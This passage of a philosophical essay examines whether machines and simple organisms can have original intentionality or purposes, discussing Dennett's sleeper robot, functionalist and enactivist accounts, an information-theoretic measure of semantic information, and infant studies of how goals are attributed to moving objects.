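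The view's main weakness is that Searle didn't say which causal powers matter. Neuroscientists might discover them, and that is the evidence he would accept. Until then, his theory gives no way to tell whether an octopus or an unfamiliar kind of robot has them, except by how closely its insides resemble ours. He later added that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Anyone who accepts this has to settle whether a robot can feel before deciding whether it can intend. The point about water and lightning doesn't depend on this later claim.

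### The robot that guards a sleeper

In 1987 Dennett attacked the idea of original intentionality with a thought experiment. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. Your children won't be there to look after the capsule, and you can't rely on their descendants. A fixed building with a good supply of energy could house it, but couldn't get out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule.

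You will be unconscious, so the robot has to manage by itself. It must find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, and yours will have to compete or ally with them. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to pursue. Some of these goals may be mistakes, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different cause.

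Searle, Fodor and others had said that artefacts have only derived intentionality. If so, the robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, however well it copes. Dennett then pointed out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. The argument has three premises:

1. The robot's purposes are merely derived, because its builder designed it to serve the sleeper.
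2. Human beings stand to their genes as the robot stands to the sleeper.
3. If this relation makes the robot's purposes merely derived, it does the same to ours.

It follows that our own purposes are derived. Dennett accepted this, but he thought our purposes were still real and that a robot's could be just as real. His opponents have to reject one of the argument's premises.

The first premise uses "derived" in two senses. A fuel gauge is about petrol only because people read it that way. But suppose that in 2250 the robot finds a hot spring and plans a pipe to bring its heat to the capsule. Its builder never heard of the spring, and nobody is awake to interpret the plan. The robot owes its *ability* to plan to its builder, as a child may owe her ability to read to her teacher, but it doesn't follow that anyone gave the plan its meaning. Fred Dretske conceded something like this when he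 told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have it when first made. Dennett replied, correctly, that no clear line separates learning from using what one has learned. But the two can still differ, and Dretske's concession is enough to make the first premise doubtful.

The second premise has had the most hostile reception. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) said he had been dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed it as too radical, since the biology behind it was not even controversial. But the premise goes beyond the biology. The sleeper wanted to reach 2401, whereas genes don't want anything, and Dennett himself said they could not be more stupid. He instead gave the role of designer to natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing.

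He saw this as an advantage. If every purpose came from an earlier one, the series would go back forever, so it must start with something that produces purposes without having thoughts. His opponents can accept that history but argue that if nothing before animals had purposes in the full sense, animals' purposes can't be derived from earlier ones and must be the original ones. So far, the dispute is largely about what "derived" means.

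Dennett would still disagree with Searle and Fodor if everyone agreed to call human purposes original, as another of his examples shows. A drinks machine built to accept American quarters is taken to Panama, where it works just as well with quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. A balboa puts the machine into the same internal state as a quarter. In Ohio, accepting a balboa was an error, but in Panama it is correct once the owner has chosen the machine for that job. If the machine arrived by accident and nobody has yet given it a job, Dennett thinks there is no answer to what its state means. He says the same about people. When our history and behaviour fit two interpretations of a thought equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right, whereas Searle and Fodor believe there is.

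Defenders of self-maintenance reply that the relation in the second premise isn't the same in the two cases, because organisms produce themselves and the robot came from a factory. The role of DNA supports this reply. DNA specifies proteins, and some of those proteins copy and repair the DNA, so it is a working part of the organism it supposedly owns. The robot keeps the sleeper alive, but he does nothing to keep the robot running. An organism therefore serves something that belongs to its own organisation, unlike the robot.

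This is a good answer to the premise as it stands, but it creates a problem for anyone who thinks that artefacts can never have purposes of their own. Hardly any machine would last four centuries without repairs, so a sensible builder would make the robot replace its own parts and the tools that make them. The robot would then be producing itself. By the self-maintenance standard, it would have purposes of its own, even though it was built to serve the sleeper's, and the two could conflict.

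### The right insides, alive or not

Functionalists think that Dennett requires too little and that Searle and the defenders of life require the wrong thing. They hold that a state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of what it does inside a system, whether the system is made of cells or silicon. A belief represents how things are and combines with other beliefs to guide action. A desire represents how things are to become. An intention has a stricter role, which the American philosopher Michael Bratman described in the 1980s. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday stops debating whether to go, starts working out how to get to the airport, and turns down a dinner that evening.

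Two systems could behave alike and differ in these respects. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Attributing beliefs to it would predict its replies, but nothing inside it would function as a belief. The table would be too large to build. If each of ten turns allowed a thousand different remarks, it would need 10³⁰ entries. Dennett stressed how quickly such possibilities multiply and inferred that brains must use some compact and flexible system of representation. In practice, then, successful prediction with the intentional stance is good evidence that a system has the right sort of internal organization, even if such success isn't what having a mind consists in.

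The philosopher Christian List has built a theory on that distinction. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he compares the success of the intentional stance to a driving licence, which is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. His three conditions for free will, which do not include feeling anything, are that a system acts on beliefs and desires, that it has alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs, desires or intentions cause what it does.

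The condition about causes suggests a test. Suppose a delivery robot goes through the park and seems to have planned that route. By List's standard, the plan is the cause if the robot would not have gone that way without it, and would still have gone that way with the same plan in slightly different circumstances, such as rain. Engineers could check both conditions by altering the robot's internal states. List also cites research that found individual units in language models that track places and dates, and Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a model might form beliefs about the world because accurate ones help it predict words. Levinstein and Herrmann regard this as largely an empirical question.

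List refuses to attribute free will to thermostats and chess computers because simpler explanations of their behaviour are enough. He argues that a chess computer follows a rule that takes it from each position to the next. This argument is not entirely convincing, because the obvious way to state the rule is "make the move with the highest score", and the score encodes the computer's goal, as he partly admits in a footnote. He also says that an AI system may have free will if its complexity makes other explanations infeasible in practice. But Nozick's Martians would find those explanations feasible, so List hasn't fully escaped the dependence on observers that he wanted to avoid. His test of causes avoids it better, since its result is the same whoever carries it out.

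The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton doubt that a single line divides agents from everything else. Their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) describes seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world and oneself, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from failed expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva and a simple robot vacuum cleaner both score low. The larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The robot learns the layout of a room by moving around it, and starts up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some agency, so being alive is not a requirement on their view.

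As evidence, they look for behaviour best explained as using information and internal resources to accomplish a task. A grain of sand might trace the same path as the larva, but the current would completely explain the grain's movements. If somebody moves the sofa, a vacuum cleaner that can learn should bump into it, revise its map and clean round it next time. A motion-sensitive light switch has one fixed response and no map to revise.

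Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can be agents in a minimal sense, because they learn from feedback on how well their interactions with an environment are going. He adds that those that use a model of the environment to search through possible futures may even act for reasons. Applying his criteria requires knowing how a system learned and how it selects its actions, as well as what it does. Leonard Dung, like Chai and Railton, prefers a profile to a single verdict, and compares systems by goal-directedness, autonomy, effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, writing about ChatGPT, required both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They found the case for representations fairly strong but the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. If a model recommends a different course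 of action when someone rewords the question, there is little evidence that it wants either one.

A critic can object that all these criteria overlook where the goals come from. Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, which choose only the steps towards them, whereas animals and people also revise their final goals. A functionalist can reply that an architect fully intends to build the hospital her client asked for. The critic will say that the architect took the job for reasons of her own, such as the fee. But she wants the fee to live comfortably, and, as Dennett observed, nobody needs a further motive for wanting comfort. So if she differs from the machine here, it can't be because she chose her most basic desires. Defenders of self-maintenance would say she differs because she has a body that will suffer or die if she neglects those desires.

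## Whether staying alive amounts to having something in mind

The architect's body gives her something to lose, but a lettuce has something to lose too. It dies without water, yet hardly anyone thinks it has water in mind. Defenders of self-maintenance therefore have to show that being able to fare well or badly is enough for wanting or representing something. If they want to exclude machines, they have to show that it is also necessary.

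### What sugar is to a bacterium

Suppose that sugar really is good for a bacterium, regardless of what any observer thinks, so the bacterium needs it. This doesn't show that the bacterium wants sugar, because needing something is different from wanting it. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C for centuries before anyone had heard of it, and many smokers want cigarettes they would be better off without.

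If the bacterium represented sugar, it could be wrong about it. It can certainly fail, since mutants that swim towards a sugar they can't digest end up no better fed. But something can fail without being wrong. Someone who jumps for a ledge and misses may have judged the distance correctly and slipped. For the bacterium to be wrong, one of its states would have to mean that there is food ahead, not just keep it swimming. Its need for food doesn't settle whether any of its states means that.

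A person can also want sugar when there is none in the house. In water without any sugar, *E. coli* swims and tumbles much as it does in evenly sweetened water, so its movements give little sign that sugar is what it lacks. It has a short memory, because it compares the concentration over the last second or so with the concentration a few seconds earlier. But this memory soon fades, and it only changes how likely the next tumble is.

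Unlike the bacterium, a bird that hides seeds in autumn is guided in winter by its memory of a place it can't see from where it sits. The memory may have had no effect on its behaviour for weeks. If a squirrel has emptied the store, the bird still flies there and digs, because it is wrong about where the food is. Both the bird and the bacterium keep themselves alive, so self-maintenance can't explain this difference. Saying that the bacterium wants sugar in a minimal sense adds nothing to saying that it needs sugar and has a mechanism that tends to bring it to sugar. Whether either of them feels hungry is a separate question.

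### The circle and the arrow

Villalobos and Ward argue that enactivists get from needs to purposes by reading human purposes into cells. In *Living systems*, they examine an argument by the enactivist philosopher Evan Thompson. A bacterium's movement affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. Thompson thinks this loop makes the bacterium a self with a perspective, to which some things in its surroundings matter.

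Villalobos and Ward reply that if the organism and its surroundings form a circle, nothing in the circle makes the sugar the target, because a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning and doesn't point at anything. They suggest that we see the organism as directed at its environment because we watch it from there.

An enactivist might answer that the bacterium is selective, since it responds to sugar and ignores most other things. But a candle flame is also selective, because it depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, and so is hot water, which takes material from tea leaves but not from the bag. Neither circularity nor selectiveness alone gives a system a direction, so Villalobos and Ward ask why the two together should.

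*Living systems* is right to ask for an explanation, but its comparison with a circle would also apply to a thermostat and a room, which form a loop too. Changing the thermostat's setting moves the temperature to the new value, which shows that the loop regulates temperature. The bacterium's loop is also asymmetric because the bacterium can't exist without food, while sugar can exist without bacteria. These facts don't depend on the observer's point of view. *Living systems* also sets aside Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity, which a flame doesn't meet.

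These replies show that the bacterium has needs and that its behaviour has a direction, but not that sugar appears to it *as* anything. The objection therefore still applies to Thompson's talk of a perspective.

Villalobos and Ward later accused enactivists of anthropomorphism, and several commentators replied. According to *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, enactivists do attempt a rigorous scientific justification of their claims about purpose, and if anything they pay too little attention to human experience. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the charge can be turned against Villalobos and Ward. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* defends a modern kind of anthropomorphism as compatible with today's life sciences. A hypothesis about cells can be correct even if human experience suggested it,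 but it needs support from something other than that experience, such as a difference in how cells and flames work.

### Directedness without content

In *Evolving Enactivism*, the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin offer a compromise. They argue that the simplest minds are directed at things without representing them as being any particular way. They call this *Ur-intentionality*, from the German prefix for "original". A state has content, in their sense, only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. A frog's snap is aimed at the fly, but on their view nothing in the frog represents the fly, accurately or inaccurately. People acquire content by learning a public language and the practice of making claims that others can correct.

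This proposal dissolves the dispute over whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because it holds that the signal has no content. It also fits the bacterium, whose steering can fail without being false. Hutto and Myin take over teleosemantics but remove its claims about meaning, arguing that "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy." They still use natural selection to explain what an organism's responses target, so even this modest kind of directedness doesn't come from self-maintenance alone.

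Their view is less convincing for birds. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson, commenting on their work, described how some young songbirds learn. A bird hears an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, its song is poor, but it gradually gets closer to the one it heard. If the bird is deaf by then, it never gets the song right. Thomson concludes that the bird has stored a representation of the song and corrects its singing by comparing the two.

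Myin answered that hearing the song changes the bird's brain and that these changes shape its later learning, so there is no need to mention content. But a shopping list can be described in the same way, as pencil marks that affect where someone walks in a supermarket, and the marks still mean "eggs". Describing the physical changes in the bird's brain therefore doesn't show that they lack content. The bird compares its present sounds with a song it can no longer hear, and it can get that song wrong. Unless Hutto and Myin explain why getting the song right or wrong isn't a matter of accuracy, their account fits bacteria better than birds.

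In his review of Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, Evan Thompson (2018) objects that they have let their opponents define "content". He thinks a creature's behaviour can have content without any internal symbol that stands for an object. The content includes how the object appears to the creature, which depends on the creature's body, skills and needs. A chair, for example, appears differently to a tired adult and to a baby learning to stand. Thompson adds that Hutto and Myin don't explain how creatures without any mental content could develop a language. *From Deed to Word* raises a different objection, that making claims is an extension of action, so minds that make claims don't differ in kind from simpler ones.

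Part of this dispute is about the word "content". Thompson's point about the chair is plausible because adults and babies do much else that shows how things appear to them. A bacterium needs sugar and swims towards it, but it is harder to say what else would be involved in sugar appearing to it in one way rather than another. Thompson denies that the norms of basic cognition reduce to biological ones, but he doesn't identify an irreducible norm for a bacterium.

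### What a correlation is worth

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, mathematically define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence. If a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places has food, and another 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival, only the 1 bit about food is semantic.

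They find the useful part of a system's information about its environment by scrambling the link between the two and working out how that affects the system's survival. Suppose each bird that has hidden food is moved to a randomly chosen forest. The birds and forests are the same as before, but the birds' memories no longer match their surroundings, and after a year more birds will have died than if they had stayed. Rocks swapped between fields last as long as they would have anyway, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm sea is much the same an hour later. So the measure separates birds from hurricanes without anyone having to decide how many constraints a hurricane has.

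Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system maintains itself by its entropy, S, which is higher when the system's probability is spread over more states:

S = −Σ p log₂ p

Viability is the negative of the entropy of the system's states at some later time, V = −S. The value of the information is the viability lost by scrambling it:

value = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

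Entropy is used because a bacterium's atoms form a living bacterium in only a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements. If the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is probably dead.

In an invented example, a cell has two living microstates (complete arrangements of its parts) and 1,024 dead ones. Within each group, all microstates are equally likely. The cell survives with a probability of 0.9 when its sensor tracks food, and 0.5 when the link between sensor and food is scrambled.

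S(actual) = 0.47 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) ≈ 2.37 bits

S(scrambled) = 1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 6.50 bits

The first number in each sum is the uncertainty about whether the cell is alive. The rest is the uncertainty about which living state (1 bit) or dead state (10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰) it is in, weighted by the probability that it is alive or dead. The value of the information is about 4.13 bits.

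This figure depends heavily on the number of possible dead states. If there were about a million (2²⁰), the value would be about 8.13 bits, although the information would save no more cells. The measure fails if there are few dead states. Suppose there is only one, and scrambling reduces the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0. The entropy falls from 1.37 bits to 0 because the cell is now certain to be in that one state. The value is therefore −1.37 bits, so the measure treats the information that kept the cell alive as harmful.

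Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state. As an alternative, they discuss defining viability as the probability of being in one of the living states, which gives sensible values of 0.4 and 0.9 in these two examples. But this requires specifying the living states, which is extremely hard for a real bacterium. *The Physics of Life* (2025) mentions another option, measuring how well a system avoids a death-like state that it cannot leave.

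The scientist also chooses the viability function, the time period and the system's boundary. This is awkward for Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who had criticised other theories for letting scientists assign a system's goals from outside. They reply that their measure applies to every physical system, that almost any goal requires the system to continue existing, and that scientists may be able to derive viability from the system's own dynamics.

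*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a simulated bacterium on a ten-by-ten grid. Its weight starts at 1, falls by 0.05 at each step and rises by 0.2 when it finds food, up to a maximum of 1. It dies when its weight reaches 0, so it can last about twenty steps without eating. It senses up to nine pieces of food nearby. If that number falls or is zero, it moves at random; otherwise it keeps going straight.

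The researchers limited how many pieces of food a simulated bacterium could sense and measured viability as the proportion of runs in which it was still alive. Bacteria limited to four pieces survived nearly as often as those that could sense nine, but survival dropped significantly at a limit of three or lower. In the environment with the least food, a limit of three was enough to keep survival within 10 per cent of the best rate. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023) likewise found that a simulated forager's expected lifetime fell sharply once the noise in its sensor passed a critical level.

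The bacterium in the first of these studies was a computer program. The formulas refer only to the probabilities of states, so they apply to cells, robots and simulations alike. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies them to an engineered drug delivery system. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes a measure in which viability is no longer primary. If Kolchinsky and Wolpert are right about what makes information matter to an organism, information can matter to a machine in the same way.

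They also claim that their measure allows for misrepresentation, because information can have a negative value. In their main model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one has food. When it moves towards the food, its information is worth about 22.1 bits. When they reverse its movements so that it flees from the food, the value is about −13.7 bits. But the fleeing agent still has accurate information about where the food is, and it starves because of how it uses that information. A false belief can also save a life. A walker who wrongly thinks a valley is full of snakes may stay out of it and so avoid a landslide.

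Kolchinsky and Wolpert separately define what a state is about, and their definition faces the problem of the frog and the pellet. They define a state's content as the probability of each condition of the environment when the system is in that state, after scrambling every correlation that doesn't affect viability. If one in twenty of the frog's signals comes from a pellet, the signal's content includes a 5 per cent chance of a pellet, so snapping at one isn't clearly a mistake. Teleosemantics can exclude the pellet because pellets never fed the frog's ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore history so that their theory can cover newly made systems. This would allow Swampman to have semantic information, but they can't then explain the frog's error by what its signal was selected for.

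### Dying for something else

Self-maintenance could still be necessary for a mind even if it isn't enough. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* gives staying alive as its example of a goal that originates inside an organism. But people and animals also pursue goals that lead to their deaths.

In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland while demanding to be treated as political prisoners. For weeks their bodies kept maintaining themselves by burning fat and then muscle, while the men refused food. Some of them kept refusing after they had seen others die, which counts against the view that a hunger striker wants to live and is betting that the government will give in.

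The case is also a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. If a hunger striker refuses a drink because he knows it contains glucose, this knowledge shortens his life and so has a negative value. By their standard it misrepresents the world, even though he is right about the drink.

Many animals die for their young. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Biologists explain such behaviour by inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. The British biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour a costly act when

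r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the animal gives up, b is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is ½. If an animal gives up two offspring by dying but its siblings have six more, then ½ × 6 = 3, which is more than 2, so genes for the sacrifice can spread.

As with the salmon, this explains the sacrifice by natural selection, not by anything that keeps the dying animal alive. It also doesn't identify what a human agent is trying to do. The hunger strikers weren't all brothers, and although their loyalty may depend on capacities that evolved when people lived mostly among relatives, that would explain only where the loyalty came from. A man may run into a burning house to save his adopted daughter even though he knows she doesn't carry his genes.

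Other projects have nothing to do with survival. Someone may spend years on a crossword dictionary or a proof in geometry. A woman of ninety may plant walnut trees that won't bear a full crop until long after her death, too late for the result to help keep her alive.

These cases refute the claim that every purpose serves survival. Most defenders of self-maintenance need only the weaker claim that nothing can have purposes unless it maintains itself. The old woman and the hunger strikers aren't counterexamples to that claim, because they maintained themselves at least long enough to form their plans. But the weaker claim still needs a reason. A violinist needs oxygen to play, but oxygen doesn't determine which notes are right. If survival likewise doesn't set the standard by which the walnut trees succeed or fail, it could be something that humans need in order to have purposes but other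 systems might not.

### Habits and identities

Enactivists can reply that a person maintains more than a body. Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed this idea in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). A habit can sustain itself, because performing it makes a person more likely to perform it again, and it weakens if she stops. *Living systems* quotes a related claim by Thompson that the circular organisation of perception and action produces a "sensorimotor self", in addition to the bodily self that metabolism produces.

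Suppose a woman goes for a walk every evening, and her habit has a strength between 0 and 1. It loses a tenth of its strength each day, and each walk adds 0.1. She goes out only if the strength is above 0.5. If she walks daily, the strength stays at 1. After six days in bed with flu, it is about 0.53, so she goes out again and the habit recovers. After seven days, it is about 0.48, so she stays at home and the habit fades. Like a cell, the habit can continue only within a certain range, although missing her walks doesn't threaten her life.

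Habits also support one another. A pianist practises because she has concerts, gets concerts because she plays well, and has friends who expect her to play. Together these sustain her identity as a pianist. On this view, she has reason to protect her hands because an injury would threaten that identity, even if it didn't threaten her survival. This extends the self-maintenance account to many projects that inclusive fitness explains poorly.

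But a pattern can sustain itself without being anyone's purpose. People take a short cut across a lawn because others have worn a path there, and their feet keep the grass from growing back. The path would disappear if they stopped, but nobody thinks it wants people to walk on it. Similarly, a man's habit of biting his nails may be very robust even though he is trying to break it. If we say that his effort maintains a different pattern, such as his identity as a well-groomed man, we need independent evidence of that pattern, because otherwise we could invent one to fit anything he did.

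The hunger strikers are difficult for this account too. A striker's habits and commitments will die with him, whereas if he ate, he might have decades to rebuild them, so it is hard to say that he starves his body to preserve his identity as a republican. Perhaps he aims to be faithful to his cause for as long as he lives. That seems a better description, but being faithful is a different standard from continuing to exist. Or perhaps the pattern he sustains is the republican movement, which can outlive him, but then the self that his action maintains is no longer his.

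Even if habits give people purposes, it isn't clear that habits require metabolism. Every human habit depends on a living brain, but the walking example represented a habit using only a number that falls with time and rises with each performance. A robot could have a habit of that kind. Thompson treats a cell's self-production as one case of autonomy, and he allows that an artificial agent or robot may someday be autonomous and adaptive.

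Villalobos and Dewhurst (2018), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that computers can already meet two enactive criteria for autonomy. Their example is a physical Turing machine, a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. They claim that its operations form a closed loop and that its own structure determines how it changes. The second point supports their argument less than it seems to, because Maturana thought it was true of every physical system. The machine also seems to lack precariousness, since its processes don't depend on one another to continue. Villalobos and Dewhurst suggest only briefly that someone could design a precarious one.

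Enactivists who want to exclude such machines could say that habits matter only to a being that already has bodily needs. A pianist's career would then matter to her because she can also go hungry or be hurt. This view is coherent, but the argument from habits doesn't support it, because that argument was meant to show how a pattern can set its own standard without serving the body. Its defenders would also have to explain why a hunger striker's cause should matter to him only because he has a body, when he is starving that body for the cause.

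## How infants and adults tell agents from mechanisms

People decide at a glance whether something wants anything, from how it looks and moves. They can conclude that a stranger wants to cross the road without knowing anything about her metabolism. In section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say that something has sensations, that it sees or is blind, or that it is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one.

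On one reading, Wittgenstein was stating a rule of our language. He called his inquiry "a grammatical one", which clears up misunderstandings about the use of words. On this reading, someone who says that a stone is blind is misusing the word "blind" rather than making a factual mistake about stones. "Blind" contrasts with "sighted", and neither word has a use when applied to stones. No experiment could refute such a rule, just as none could refute the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess.

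On the other reading, Wittgenstein was reporting how people respond. *Only of a Living Human Being* (2021) begins with a television film of a giant squid under threat, whose reaction immediately struck the writer as fear. Wittgenstein remarked that it is hard to imagine a stone in pain, but that the difficulty disappears when we look at a wriggling fly. Psychologists can test such a claim by finding out which features trigger the response and whether only living things have them.

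The readings are compatible, since words for sensations could hardly have acquired a shared use if people didn't respond alike. But they have different implications for a machine that behaves like a person. If the remark is a rule, it may be correct to say that the machine sees, because it "behaves like" a human being. If the remark reports a response, the response could be a mistake, like jumping back from a stick that looks like a snake. Wittgenstein also considered the objection that in fairy tales a pot can see and hear. People sometimes use these words in play, which complicates any experiment that asks them to describe what they see.

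### Shapes that seem to chase

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One gave an almost purely geometrical description. The others wrote about living beings, usually people in a connected story. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* reports that later researchers got similar results from adults and children.

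The students knew they were watching shapes, so they may only have been telling a story. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl (2009) avoided this problem by giving people a task they could fail. Many discs moved around a screen, and on some trials one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". Viewers had to say whether there was a chase. The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the direct line to the sheep. Viewers detected the chase easily if the wolf stayed within 30 degrees of that line, but did much worse when it could stray by 60 degrees or more.

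A wolf that strays this far is still an effective pursuer. If its heading is equally likely to be anywhere within an angle θ on either side of the direct line, the average share of its speed that carries it towards the sheep is

sin θ / θ, with θ in radians.

This comes to about 95 per cent for 30 degrees, 83 per cent for 60 and 64 per cent for 90. So people fail to notice real pursuits, and they also see pursuits that aren't happening. In a later study, Gao, Scholl and Gregory McCarthy showed viewers arrowheads that moved at random but always pointed at a moving disc, and the viewers had a strong impression that the arrowheads were hunting it.

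According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies a few days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. They may find such movement interesting without seeing it as directed at a goal.

### Detours, hands and boxes

Infants can't describe what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. In a typical experiment, psychologists repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then change it in one of two ways. If infants look longer at one change, they probably found it more surprising or more different from what came before.

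György Gergely and colleagues (1995) used this method with 12-month-olds. The infants watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the block. The small circle either made the same jump, over nothing, or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen that movement many times and had never seen the circle go straight. Infants who had first watched the circle jump when the block wasn't in its way showed no such difference.

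*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports a more recent result of the same kind. In one experiment, 24 infants of the same age saw one character remove an obstacle from another's path. The infants looked longer if the second character then made a needless detour than if it went straight to its object. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were that many times as probable if infants expected the direct route as if they didn't. The experiment was a check on an earlier one in which infants showed no sign of understanding that the first character was helping. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, studied whether infants connect a chase between two balls with its likely ending, and controlled for the total amount of motion in the different endings.

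These infants seem to use something close to James's criterion, because they expect the means to change with the obstacles while the end stays the same. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra have argued that an infant can make this prediction from the goal, the obstacles and the available routes, without thinking about minds or supposing that the circle wants anything.

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants of 6 and 9 months a person reaching for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The toys then changed places. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) recounts that infants looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to the new place for the same toy. They had apparently connected the reach with the toy and not with the place. When a rod about the size of an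 arm touched the toy instead, 9-month-olds didn't show this pattern.

Several later experiments seemed to support the idea that infants think only people have goals. Infants didn't show Woodward's pattern when the hand wore a metallic glove, and 9-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as having a goal only if they could see a person holding it. Infants' own experience also appears to matter, since 3-month-olds show the pattern after practice at reaching.

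Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested this conclusion with 5-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to people. If infants learn about goals from people and only later extend the idea to other things, infants this young shouldn't attribute a goal to a box. The infants first saw a box move back and forth, apparently by itself. It then repeatedly approached one of two objects. After the objects changed places, infants looked longer if the box approached the other object, just as Woodward's infants had with the hand. Perhaps infants hadn't attributed a goal to the rod because it reached in from the side of the stage, so they couldn't see whether it moved by itself. *Goal representation in the infant brain* adds that infants' brains can encode the goals of actions the infants couldn't perform, so they must sometimes recognise goals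 without matching what they see to their own movements.

*Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites many findings that self-propulsion is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal. Infants are more likely to attribute one when they see something vary how it pursues its target. Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie found in 2007 that infants could treat even a rod as having a goal if it moved by itself, approached an object in different ways and had a visible effect on it.

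Infants are also more likely to treat an object as an agent if it responds to them. In 1998 Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-olds a furry object without a face. The infants tended to look where it turned, as they would with a person, if it beeped and flashed in reply to their babbling and movements, but not if it made the same noises at random. Beier and Carey (2013) conclude that infants have several redundant ways of detecting an agent, so they can rely on one cue when another is missing.

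Infants also distinguish a thing that can move itself from a thing with the insides of an animal. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, found that infants of about 5 or 6 months were surprised when an inert box suddenly reversed direction, but not when a self-propelled one did. Yet according to *There's something inside*, infants aren't surprised to find that a self-propelled box is hollow, unless it also has features such as fur or a person has interacted with it socially. Fur and eyes may matter because they are biological, or only because infants have seen them on other agents.

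The infants in these experiments had no evidence that the object needed anything to survive. Infants can therefore attribute a goal to an object without evidence that it maintains itself, though this leaves open whether self-maintenance is what makes such an attribution true. The cues can also mislead infants, since the box only appeared to propel itself.

Some related findings have not replicated. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, worked with two of the original experimenters to repeat an experiment on whether two-year-olds anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. Only about half of the 160 children looked to where the person was about to act, even when predicting this didn't require them to think about a false belief. The results on goals come from a different measure, how long infants look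 after an event, so this failure doesn't overturn them. But it is a reason to give more weight to effects that several laboratories have found.

### A hand slips, and a machine slips

Eighteen-month-olds readily copy what an adult does with an unfamiliar toy. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, the American psychologist Andrew Meltzoff (1995) used this tendency to find out what children think the adult is doing. He had five toys built so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell whose halves came apart if someone pulled hard. Others included a loop that fitted over a prong and a string of beads that went into a cylinder.

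Forty children took part, ten in each of four groups. One group saw an adult complete the act with each toy three times. Another group saw him fail three times. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell and then the other, and the loop fell to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. He showed no disappointment and never said what he was doing. A third group saw him handle the toys without attempting the act, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

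The children who had seen only failures completed 40 of their 50 acts, and those who had seen successes completed 38. The other two groups completed 10 and 12. Eight of the ten children who saw failures completed the act with the very first toy they received, so they didn't have to learn the adult's aim during the experiment. They took only about five seconds on average, so they weren't finding the result by trial and error. They could have copied the adult's slips, since nine of the ten children who only saw the adult handle the toys copied at least one of those pointless movements.

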